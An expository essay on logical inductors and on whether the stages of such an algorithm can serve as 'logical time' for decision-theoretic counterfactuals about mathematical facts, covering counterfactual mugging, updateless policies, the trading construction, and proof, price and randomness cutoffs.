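# The stages of a logical inductor as a model of logical time

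## Counterfactuals about mathematical facts

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them in stages as it receives more theorems. Several writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions, have suggested treating those stages as moments of "logical time", an informal ordering of mathematical facts by dependence or order of discovery. They want to make sense of counterfactuals about mathematics, which are questions about what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π, were different. These questions arise in decision theory, even though mathematical facts could not have been different, because an agent that follows an algorithm has to consider what would happen if the algorithm gave a different answer, and the algorithm's answer is a mathematical fact.

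### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer running a program that you know in full. If you are unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, your uncertainty is empirical. It is about how the world is, and only observation can remove it. If you are unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and you have not done the calculation, your uncertainty is logical. This kind of uncertainty is about what a known computation outputs, or what known axioms imply, and you can remove it by thinking alone.

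People can assign probabilities to logical facts they are unsure of without much trouble. Most would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, as *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out, even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. A mathematician who has not yet tried dividing a very large number N by anything can reasonably say that N is prime with probability about 1/ln N.

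Ordinary probability theory does not allow these numbers. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Yuan gives the same result in terms of models, the structures in which a set of axioms holds. Coherent probabilities that give the axioms probability 1 amount to picking one of those models at random, and a theorem is true in all of them, so it also has probability 1. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and the axioms of arithmetic settle every digit of π.

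### Zero divided by zero

The 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8. Someone who has computed it might still want to ask what would follow if it were odd. Write O for "the digit is odd" and B for any statement whose probability is of interest on that supposition. The definition of conditional probability is

P(B | O) = P(B and O) / P(O).

Once the reasoner knows that the digit is even, P(O) is 0. "B and O" cannot be more probable than O, so the numerator is also 0, and the ratio 0/0 is undefined for every B. Plain logic doesn't help either, because everything follows from a false assumption. Both "if the digit is odd, then 2 + 2 = 4" and "if the digit is odd, then 2 + 2 = 5" are provable.

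It is also unclear how much else should change along with the digit. Would a second method of computing π also give an odd result, or would the two methods disagree? For physical events, a causal model can settle such questions. Suppose you guess heads and the coin lands tails. Had you guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails, because your guess doesn't affect the coin. Someone who held fixed "the guess was wrong" instead of the coin would wrongly conclude that a guess of tails would have made the coin land heads. There is no agreed equivalent of a causal model for mathematical facts. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on functional decision theory (in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its own algorithm), suggests inferring the dependencies from a reasoner's probabilities, by checking which facts become independent of each other given which others. This works only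 while the facts are still uncertain, because the probabilities no longer show such a pattern once they are all 0 or 1.

### Why an agent needs the question

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, where it will take exactly one action. If the agent knows its own program and surroundings well enough, every other action has probability 0, so the expected utility conditional on any of those actions is 0/0, which is undefined. An onlooker does not have this difficulty. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, observes that someone outside a decision problem can swap in different agents and see how each fares, while an agent inside the problem faces one fixed situation.

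A little randomness makes the ratio defined without making it right. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that nearly always takes a poor action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on its taking the best action, its circuits are probably damaged, so the best action looks bad for a reason that has nothing to do with its consequences. (A related trap, the five-and-ten problem, catches an agent whose false belief about the better option keeps it from ever trying that option.)

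The problem is harder when another agent runs the same computation. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent evaluates an act only by what it causes, so it holds the other player's move fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 2p and defecting has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better for every p. But this calculation relies on cases where the same program produces different outputs from the same input. Soares and Fallenstein would have the agent ask what follows if the program outputs "cooperate". By this method, the agent should cooperate, because the supposition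 changes both moves. Many decision theorists disagree and think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy. Both sides need a counterfactual, but they disagree about which one to use.

The copy does not have to be perfect either. If the opponent matches an agent's move 90% of the time, the agent's average payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 when it defects.

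*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) models an agent as a program S that receives an input X and must return an output. The agent's choice of output determines what S returns to every program that calls it on X. It also determines what happens in programs that contain a different routine logically bound to give the same output. The agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out these consequences. Dai described building such a subroutine as an open problem.

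### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor may also respond to what an agent would have done in a situation that never occurred. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with larger sums than those used here. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss. The problem is whether the agent should pay, given that the coin has landed tails and the two will never meet again.

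Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars, and one that would refuse has an expected gain of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs 10 dollars and gains nothing. One commenter on Nesov's post held to the later view, arguing that the coin has already landed, the agent has lost, and there is no next round. Another considered the case where the coin lands heads and Omega keeps the 100 dollars because it foresaw a refusal. The commenter argued that the agent would then wish it were the kind that pays, which requires handing over the money when the coin lands tails.

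An updateless agent pays. To choose updatelessly is to choose as one would have wanted to before learning a given fact. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version in which the agent compares whole policies, a policy being a mapping from observations to actions. It picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P₀(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, P₀ is the agent's prior (its probabilities before any observation), and U(w, π) is the utility of following π in world w. It then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. Seeing tails leaves P₀ alone and only tells the agent which line of the policy to carry out.

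An agent that fixes its policy in advance can still use evidence. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and an agent must state the probability that each ball will be red. The best policy is to state the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent following this policy behaves just like one that updates.

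It does mean that the decision to pay depends on the prior. Commenters on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Let No-mega's reward be 100 dollars, and let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth 45(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 100p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

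### A coin made of mathematics

The coin toss can be replaced with a calculation. Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which the agent has never worked out. The digit is 8, so Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent 100 dollars, provided that the agent would have paid the 10 dollars in the even case. A logical coin is a mathematical fact, like this one, that is hard enough for the agent to compute that it can stand in for a coin toss.

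Whether the change of coin matters is disputed. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) imagined a safe that opens when you solve a certain mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is ordinary empirical ignorance, and it feels exactly like not knowing the solution, so the commenter asked why the two should be treated differently. Another commenter, who leaned towards refusing to pay, replied that an agent learns from a coin toss where it is within a collection of possible worlds, whereas a mathematical discovery can change the collection itself, and with it the value of every policy.

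Even Omega's side of the bargain is hard to state precisely. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have had to work out what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, but an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. Omega can avoid this problem by running the agent's program on a false report that the digit is even. This computation is well defined as long as the agent trusts the report.

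### The missing prior

"Go back to the prior" is a clear instruction for the coin, because there was a time before the toss, when each side of the fair coin had probability 1/2. There was no time before a digit of π was determined, so the prior probability that it is odd is only defined once we specify whose probability it is and how much mathematics that reasoner is allowed to know.

When an agent imagines not knowing a mathematical fact, its decision can depend on what else it still knows. In *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, the logical coin is the first digit of a tower of five 2s, or 2 to the power 65,536, which begins with a 2. Omega asks for 10 dollars if the first digit is even and would have paid 9 dollars if it were odd. At fifty-fifty odds, the policy of paying loses half a dollar on average. But the first digits of numbers like this tend to follow Benford's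 law, under which small digits are more common and an even first digit has probability 39.11%. The same policy then gains about 1.57 dollars on average. To get the second result, the agent has to imagine not knowing the digit but still knowing Benford's law. It must also assume that Omega would exist and play the same game if the digit were odd, which Omega's source code in the actual world does not guarantee.

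Demski (2018), in the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, raised the same worry about a logical coin that depends on whether a large number is prime. Demski asked how many rules of thumb about primes an agent should keep when it imagines not knowing the answer, and could find no line between thinking too little and thinking too much. The choice can change which policy is best. Near 10^100, the probability that a number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or 1 in 230. Knowing that N is odd raises it to about 1 in 115, and also knowing that N is not divisible by 3 raises it to about 1 in 77. If Omega asks for 10 dollars when N is composite and would have paid 1,000 had it been prime, paying is a good policy at 1 in 77 but a bad one at 1 in 115 or 1 in 230. A complete primality test would put the probability at 0 or 1, so there would be no gamble left.

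Uncertainty about a fact is a poor basis for deciding whether to pay Omega, because it also matters how Omega picks the fact. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and promises rewards only if they are true, an agent that is unsure of each one will pay every time and never receive a reward.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* describes an uncomfortable consequence of the idea. An agent that bets on digits of π and wants to stay consistent over time would seem to need a fixed "logical prior" from the start, and would have to keep using it even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post leaves open what such a prior could be. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai thinks that updatelessness about empirical facts fits well with modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, but finds it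 unclear what picture of reality could support updatelessness about logical facts. A believer in modal realism can care about a counterpart who saw heads, but there is no possible world in which the 10,000th digit of π is odd. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Nesov had stipulated a coin that falls the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, and still took the argument for paying seriously.

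A reasoner that learns mathematics gradually has earlier belief states in which it still assigned the digit a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The proposal is that such states, taken from the stages of a logical inductor, might serve as the missing prior. In Demski's post on policy selection, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs of an inductor that has run for only a short time. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests rewinding an inductor for a narrower purpose, to find out which mathematical facts depend on which.

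## How a logical inductor's beliefs change from stage to stage

An earlier belief state can serve as a prior only if it is clear exactly what the reasoner had proved and what it believed at that point. A logical inductor keeps what it has proved separate from what it believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical inductors by contrast with programs that search for a proof within a fixed budget. Such a program either finds the proof in time or does not, while a logical inductor also assigns probabilities to sentences it has neither proved nor refuted.

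### Theorems and prices

The theorems come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of nested finite sets of sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. The set D_n contains every theorem the inductor has received by stage n. Garrabrant and colleagues call the stages days, and compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In their standard example, D_n consists of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters, so every theorem is eventually included.

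The beliefs are a separate sequence, P_1, P_2, P_3, .... Each P_n assigns every sentence a number from 0 to 1, which can be read as a probability or as a price. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If P_n(φ) = 0.3, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 0.3 each at stage n. Stage n consists of the prices P_n and the theorems D_n.

P_n reflects only what the reasoner has worked out so far, so the probability it gives a claim can be far from the truth even when a short calculation would give the answer.

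To value a share before the answer is known, we need to specify which possibilities are still open. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. It is propositionally consistent with D_n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This is a weak test, because it ignores what the simplest sentences mean. In effect, the inductor receives statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" without being told what the numbers stand for. Suppose D_n contains "the 10,000th digit of π is odd or it is even" and nothing else about that digit. Some worlds that pass the test make the digit odd, and some make it both odd and even. The digit is in fact 8, but worlds where it is odd remain possible until D_n contains enough to exclude them using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

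### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the prices P_n. At each stage it produces a formula that takes the prices so far, including the current ones, and returns the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. An efficiently computable trader produces its formula for stage n in time polynomial in n.

The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. This rule is needed because of self-referential sentences, such as one which states that its own price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and buyers profit. If the price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would trade at every price, whereas a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells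 at another must have a price in between at which it does neither.

A trader can make money without determining which sentences are true. Suppose that, for a given digit of π, a share of "the digit is odd" costs 0.42 and a share of "the digit is even" costs 0.46. A trader buys one of each for 0.88. Once D_n contains "the digit is odd or it is even", the two shares together pay at least 1 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least 0.12.

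A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every stage n and every world propositionally consistent with D_n, is bounded below but not above. For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share at each stage. If the theorem enters the deductive process at stage t, the trader's possible loss never exceeds 0.5t. From then on, each share is worth 1 in every remaining world, so the trader gains 0.5 per stage without end.

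The lower limit excludes traders that keep raising the stakes. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and with 1,000. It makes money every time, but its possible loss also grows, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

A logical inductor over a deductive process is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. The older standard in probability theory is stricter and forbids any Dutch book, a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose. Anyone who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book against it, so only a reasoner that knew every theorem could meet this standard. A logical inductor may lose some money to traders that know more, as long as no efficient trader can keep winning without limit.

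### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. The main step is to find prices that defeat a single trader whose formula is known. For each sentence, take a trial price p, add the number of shares the trader would order at the trial prices, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + order)).

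Because the trader's formula is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost 1, sells only shares that cost 0, or does nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For instance, a trader that orders 4 − 10p shares of φ buys one share at a price of 0.3 and sells one at 0.5. It orders nothing at 0.4, so the algorithm sets the price there. In general, the algorithm tries rational prices in turn until it finds prices that limit the trader's gain at stage n to at most 2^(−n). The gains over all stages total less than 1.

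The algorithm merges the traders into a single large one. At stage n, it includes the first n traders from a list of all efficiently computable traders. Each trader k appears in many copies with budgets b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some world propositionally consistent with D_n, and it gives the copy a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the total. The budgets keep one trader's losses from cancelling out another's gains. As a result, if any trader on the list exploited the market, the merged trader would too, and the prices prevent the merged trader from doing so.

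Traders can look up theorems for themselves, but otherwise D_n affects prices only through the traders' budgets. When φ enters D_n, the worlds in which φ is false are ruled out. Traders that sold φ now have a definite loss that counts against their budgets, while traders that bought it have a profit and can trade more. No rule sets the price of φ to 1, but it tends to rise because of this shift in the traders' orders.

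The algorithm is far too slow to use, since it searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal.

### A market that is wrong on average

A sequence of sentences about π shows how trading corrects a price. Let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is odd", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Each sentence is still quick to write, because it can use the expression Ack(n, n) instead of writing the position out in full. The positions have to be this far out because a program can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n. If φ_n were about the nth digit, a trader could work out the answer by stage n.

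Suppose half of these sentences are true, no efficient method predicts which, and the market prices φ_n at 0.3 at stage n every time. A trader that buys a share gains 0.7 if the sentence is true and loses 0.3 if it is false. Its average gain per share is

½ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.3 = 0.2.

Over 1,000 shares whose sentences have been proved or refuted, that comes to about 350 − 150 = 200.

Buying every φ_n would not count as exploitation, however, because the proofs take so long that undecided shares would pile up. With m of them outstanding, the trader has to allow for a world in which all m sentences are false and it has lost 0.3m, so its possible loss has no limit. The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof never holds more than one undecided share in total. It can buy a share, wait for the deductive process to decide the sentence, and then buy again. This counts as exploitation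 because its possible loss stays small while its profits grow by about 0.2 per share forever. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these sentences at 0.3.

In the algorithm, the price corrects because the sellers run out of money. The price can stay at 0.3 while one trader keeps buying only if others keep selling, and the sellers lose 0.2 per share on average. Trader k with budget b can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) after weighting, and these limits add up to 2 over all traders and budgets. As the sellers drop out, the price that balances the orders rises towards 0.5.

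The algorithm can take a long time to correct a price. The merged trader's worth stays below 1 and the other traders can lose at most 2, so the weighted worth of any one copy stays below 3. Before weighting, the copy of trader k with budget b can be worth up to 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, the limit is 3 × 2^15 = 98,304. At 0.2 per share, the trader could make about 490,000 purchases before the algorithm had to correct the price.

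### What the theorems guarantee

Several theorems follow from the absence of exploitation. By the convergence theorem (4.1.1), the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, P_∞(φ). If the price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time and never holding more than one share. Convergence can be very slow, and no computable function bounds how long the prices of provable sentences take to get close to 1.

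These limits obey the laws of probability (limit coherence, 4.1.2). Every theorem has a limit of 1 and every refutable sentence has a limit of 0. If the axioms imply that φ and ψ are not both true, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate limits. The proofs again use traders. If the price of a theorem levelled off at 0.9, a trader could wait until D_n contained the theorem and then buy a share at every stage, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.1 per share. If the prices did not add up as required, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

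The limit is therefore a coherent reasoner of the kind that ordinary probability theory requires, and an inductor is unsure of a digit of π only at finite stages. (Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute are different, and their limits lie strictly between 0 and 1.)

A logical inductor's beliefs can become accurate before a proof is found. This distinguishes it from a much cruder procedure that assigns 0 to every sentence and changes the number to 1 on finding a proof. That procedure would also give every theorem a limit of 1, but before it had computed a digit, it would assign 0 to both "odd" and "even", which is useless as a prior.

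Suppose a program can write down the nth theorem in a sequence, φ_n, in time polynomial in n. By provability induction (4.2.1), P_n(φ_n) then approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, take two correct programs that compute digits of π by different formulas, and let φ_n say that they agree on the digit in position Ack(n, n). Running both programs would prove φ_n but take far longer than n stages, yet for large enough n the inductor is almost sure of φ_n by stage n. If the price of φ_n at stage n kept falling below 0.95, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 0.05 and start again.

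Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan made many claims without proofs, and in their telling Hardy checked enough of them to start trusting new ones he could not yet prove. Sentence n need not be matched with stage n. A program that can list the sentences can also list every second one, or only those in square positions, so the inductor also comes to believe φ_2n and φ_(n²) by stage n.

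Provability induction does not show that the inductor can predict the parities of the Ackermann digits. The correct statements about the parities are all theorems, but a program would have to compute the digits to write those statements down, and there is no known way to compute the digits efficiently.

Instead, the inductor learns how often such sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of provable or refutable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences approaches p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make from it. The method may use the market's prices and may give sentences fractional weights. By Theorem 4.4.2, on learning pseudorandom frequencies, P_n(φ_n) then approaches p. The proof uses the trader from the 0.3 market, which buys whenever the price is clearly below p, and a similar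 trader that sells whenever it is clearly above. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since every sentence in any selection from a list of theorems is true.

For the Ackermann digits, the theorem implies that the price of "the digit is odd" approaches 0.5 and the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. Both results assume that no efficient method can select a subsequence of these digits with different frequencies. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

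A price of 0.5 can be right even when it looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list with one sentence about the parity of the first Ackermann digit, then ten copies of a sentence about the second, a hundred about the third, and so on. If a late digit is even, a huge block of sentences is true, and the running proportion of true sentences rises. It may fall again at the next block, so it never settles at 0.5 and theorem 4.4.2 does not apply. Theorem 4.4.5, a stronger version, requires the right frequency only in selections spread out enough for earlier sentences to be decided before many later ones come up. It does apply here, and it still gives a price approaching 0.5.

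These results describe what happens eventually, and none of them determines the price of a particular sentence at a particular stage. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices at any finite number of stages are changed arbitrarily.

### One digit from stage to stage

Let E be the sentence "the 10,000th decimal digit of π is even", which is true. The table shows a possible history of E's price, with stages and prices invented for illustration.

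| Stage n | P_n(E) | Is E in D_n? | Reason for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 by default | No | No active trader deals in E |
| 300 | 0.50 | No | Traders treat E like other claims about parity |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | No | Even digits have been slightly more common so far |
| 3,000 | 0.47 | No | The pattern has failed on later digits |
| 6,000 | 0.98 | No | A trader has computed the digit |
| 9,000 | 0.99 | Yes | The deductive process has produced E |

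At each stage the algorithm prices only a finite list of sentences and gives all others a default price of 0. At stage 5 both E and "not E" have this default price, so the inductor has no belief about whether the digit is even or odd.

By stage 300 the inductor prices E at about 1/2, based entirely on other digits. About half of the parity claims decided so far have been true, and no trader has found a better way to predict E. The price then drifts as traders bet on an apparent pattern and lose money. Convergence allows this drift because it rules out only swings of a fixed size that continue forever.

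At stage 6,000 a trader has run a fast program for computing digits of π. The program was right about many earlier digits, so traders that bet against it have lost much of their budgets, and the price of E jumps. But E has still not been proved, so it is false in some worlds propositionally consistent with D_6000. If the program turned out to have a bug, the price could fall again.

The proof arrives by stage 9,000 and rules out every world in which E is false. The price is still 0.99, but a buyer is now guaranteed a profit of 0.01 per share, so the price must eventually approach 1.

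A sentence can therefore be settled by a proof or by its price settling, and either can happen first. E's price had more or less stopped moving by stage 6,000, and a proof had settled E by stage 9,000. The proof comes first if D_1 contains a theorem that no active trader deals in, since that theorem then has a price of 0 even though it has been proved. If the axioms don't decide a sentence, its price settles but no proof ever comes.

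This difference affects which stage represents the beliefs held before E was settled. If "settled" means proved, the last stage before the proof already prices E at about 0.98. E's price is close to 0.5 only at stages before the jump.

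## Stage order as logical time

To use the beliefs from before a fact was settled, an agent needs a time order for mathematical facts. The stages of a logical inductor provide one. But mathematical facts don't become true at particular moments, so it is not obvious that the order in which one algorithm arrives at them is related to which facts depend on which.

### Before and after in logic

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) explains logical time with the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop. The player works through the game that would follow, sees that it ends in defeat and makes a different move. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but the real move depends on its outcome, so the player is logically later than the imagined game.

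Parfit's Hitchhiker is another example. A traveller stranded in the desert asks for a lift and promises to pay on reaching town. The driver (Demski casts Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions) agrees only if the traveller's face suggests that the promise is sincere. In clock time, the driver's judgement comes before the payment. In logical time, the connection between people's expressions and their later actions comes much earlier than either. The driver has learned about that connection from other people, whose minds run computations similar to the traveller's.

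Demski offers this picture of logical time as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. Demski is interested in a formal definition only as part of a formal account of logical causality, meaning which mathematical facts depend on which. Demski thinks a picture of logical time is just a picture of logical causality, and that the word "time" adds nothing formally. If so, the stages of an inductor count as logical time only to the extent that their order follows these dependencies. MIRI's essay *Saving Time* (2021) treats the origin of logical time, and how an agent could learn it, as unknown.

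### Proofs in order

The simplest model Demski suggests is a program that proves every theorem in some order, for instance from the shortest proof to the longest. The logical time of a theorem is when the program proves it. A deductive process is a program of this kind. A counterfactual about a theorem φ would keep what the program proved before φ and allow what it proved afterwards to change.

This model has two dimensions, because a reasoner can get further by searching longer proofs or by adopting stronger axioms. Let C_n state that no proof of at most Ack(n, n) characters derives a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Each C_n is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, since a program could check every text up to that length, but a proof that works by such checking is astronomically long. Each C_n follows in a few lines if "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is added as an axiom.

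The two dimensions can put a pair of reasoners in a loop. Suppose a predictor with strong axioms finds a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent has weaker axioms but can examine proofs of any length. Going by proof length, the agent places the predictor earlier than itself and concludes that it cannot influence the prediction. An outsider can see that agents which act as if they controlled the prediction do better. (A related case, in *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, gives the stronger axioms to the agent and the more powerful means of searching for proofs to the predictor.)

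Demski thinks that logical induction merges the two dimensions, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. For example, by provability induction, an inductor that receives only theorems of Peano arithmetic is almost sure of C_n by stage n, for large n. It learns from experience what the other reasoner gets from the extra axiom, so a single number, the stage, can measure both kinds of progress.

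More time can replace stronger axioms for each C_n separately, but not for the sentence that covers them all, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence, so the inductor's price for it approaches a limit below 1. A reasoner with the extra axiom is certain of it from the start.

### Three cutoffs

"Before φ was settled" can mean at least three exact things.

The **proof cutoff** of φ is the first stage n at which all worlds propositionally consistent with D_n agree on whether φ is true. It depends only on the deductive process, so anyone can find the cutoff of a provable or refutable sentence by running the process and checking each stage. A sentence that the axioms leave open remains unsettled at every stage, so it has no proof cutoff.

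The **price cutoff** of φ is the first stage n from which the price stays within some margin ε of its limit:

|P_m(φ) − P_∞(φ)| ≤ ε for every m ≥ n.

Every sentence has a price cutoff because every price converges, but the cutoff depends on ε. Take the invented history of E, the sentence that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is even, and suppose its price converges to 1 and never falls back after stage 6,000. With ε = 0.05, the cutoff comes by stage 6,000, when the price is 0.98. With ε = 0.005, it comes after stage 9,000, when the price is still 0.99. With ε = 0.6, it comes by stage 300, when the price is still only a guess.

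A **randomness cutoff** for a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is a function f that assigns stage f(n) to φ_n and grows slowly enough that traders at that stage cannot predict φ_n better than by its overall frequency. For example, let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of π in position 10^n is even". Known methods of computing that digit take at least about 10^n steps. Traders at stage n^5 have only had time polynomial in n, so f(n) = n^5 is slow enough, assuming nobody finds a shortcut. By stage 10^n a trader could have computed the digit, so f(n) = 10^n grows too fast. The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* needs a randomness cutoff that also leaves the inductor time to form sensible beliefs.

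The table applies the definitions to four cases, with ε = 0.05 and a deductive process that lists theorems by length of proof.

| Sentence | Proof cutoff | Price cutoff | Stage under a randomness cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, from the invented history | By 9,000 | By 6,000 | 1,024 or 16,384, depending on f |
| Two correct programs agree on digit Ack(n, n) of π | Long after n | At or before n, for large n | None, since no uncertainty is left at stage n |
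| Digit Ack(n, n) of π is odd | Long after n | After n | n |
| A sentence the axioms leave open | Never | Some finite stage | None, since the definition needs sentences with a proof or disproof |

The second row follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call persistence of knowledge (4.2.3). If a program can efficiently list sentences along with the limits of their prices, then for large n the price of the nth sentence is close to its limit at stage n and at every later stage. All the limits in the second row are 1, so the price cutoff comes no later than stage n. The theorem does not give this bound for the parities in the third row, whose prices are still near 0.5 at stage n.

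The two stages for E in the last column come from two functions that are equally acceptable for the family as a whole. Both are polynomials, so the price of φ_n at the chosen stage approaches 0.5 as n grows, but this does not make either function suitable for the 10,000th digit. E is the sentence φ_4, because 10,000 is 10^4. With f(n) = n^5, the agent consults stage 4^5 = 1,024, when the price of E is near 0.5. With f(n) = n^7, it consults stage 4^7 = 16,384, long after the proof.

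Price cutoffs for single sentences are also arbitrary. Changing an inductor's prices at finitely many stages leaves it a logical inductor, so we can set the price of E to 1 at every stage before 6,000. The price cutoff of E is then stage 1, so there are no earlier beliefs to consult.

An agent's choice of definition matters because beliefs between the price cutoff and the proof cutoff are easy to distort. *Counterfactual Induction* points out that an inductor can push the price of a false sentence close to 0 long before a disproof arrives, and that traders can then distort probabilities conditional on that sentence very cheaply. Suppose "the digit is odd" costs 0.02 and "B and the digit is odd" costs 0.01, so B has a conditional probability of 0.5. If the second price falls by 0.008, the conditional probability falls to 0.1. At an earlier stage, with prices of 0.5 and 0.25, the same fall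 would have lowered it only to 0.484.

### Why no program can bound the price cutoff

An agent that relies on price cutoffs has to know when a price has stopped changing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can determine this in general, even when restricted to theorems.

Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence φ and a margin ε, it returns a stage f(φ, ε), and if φ is provable, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε at every later stage. For unprovable sentences the program may return any number. We could then find out whether φ is provable by running two searches side by side. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. The other looks for whole numbers b and n such that

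n > f(φ, 1/b) and P_n(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b.

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for numbers never does because the program's bound is correct. If φ is unprovable, the search for a proof never succeeds. The price of φ then has a limit below 1, so for some b it stays under 1 − 1/b at all late stages, and the search for numbers succeeds. Exactly one search ends, so we can decide whether φ is provable by seeing which one does. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, as Church and Turing showed in 1936, so the program f cannot exist.

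The argument requires the price of an unprovable sentence φ to stay away from 1, which again follows from a trading strategy. A trader sells one share of φ when the price is above 1/2, another when it is above 3/4, another when it is above 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the price approached 1, the trader would go on selling forever. Since φ has no proof, a world in which φ is false would always remain, and in that world every share sold makes a profit of more than 1/2, so the trader would exploit the market.

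A proof of φ limits how many more times the price of φ can be below 1 − ε, but doesn't limit how late the last time can be. After the proof, a trader that buys φ whenever it costs less than 1 − ε gains at least ε each time, and the algorithm limits the trader's total gains. A proof cutoff is easier to use in this respect because once D_n decides φ, no later stage reverses the decision.

### Facts with no order between them

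The stages at which a deductive process proves theorems put any two theorems in order, unless both are proved at the same stage. For example, the process might prove at stage 4,000 that 2^61 − 1 is prime and at stage 9,000 that the 10,000th digit of π is even. Stage order ranks these two facts, but an order of dependence would leave them unranked because neither depends on the other.

The ranking is also easy to reverse. Adding any theorem φ to every set in the process changes D_n to D_n ∪ {φ}. The new sets are still finite, nested and computable, and together they contain the same theorems as before, but φ now arrives at stage 1.

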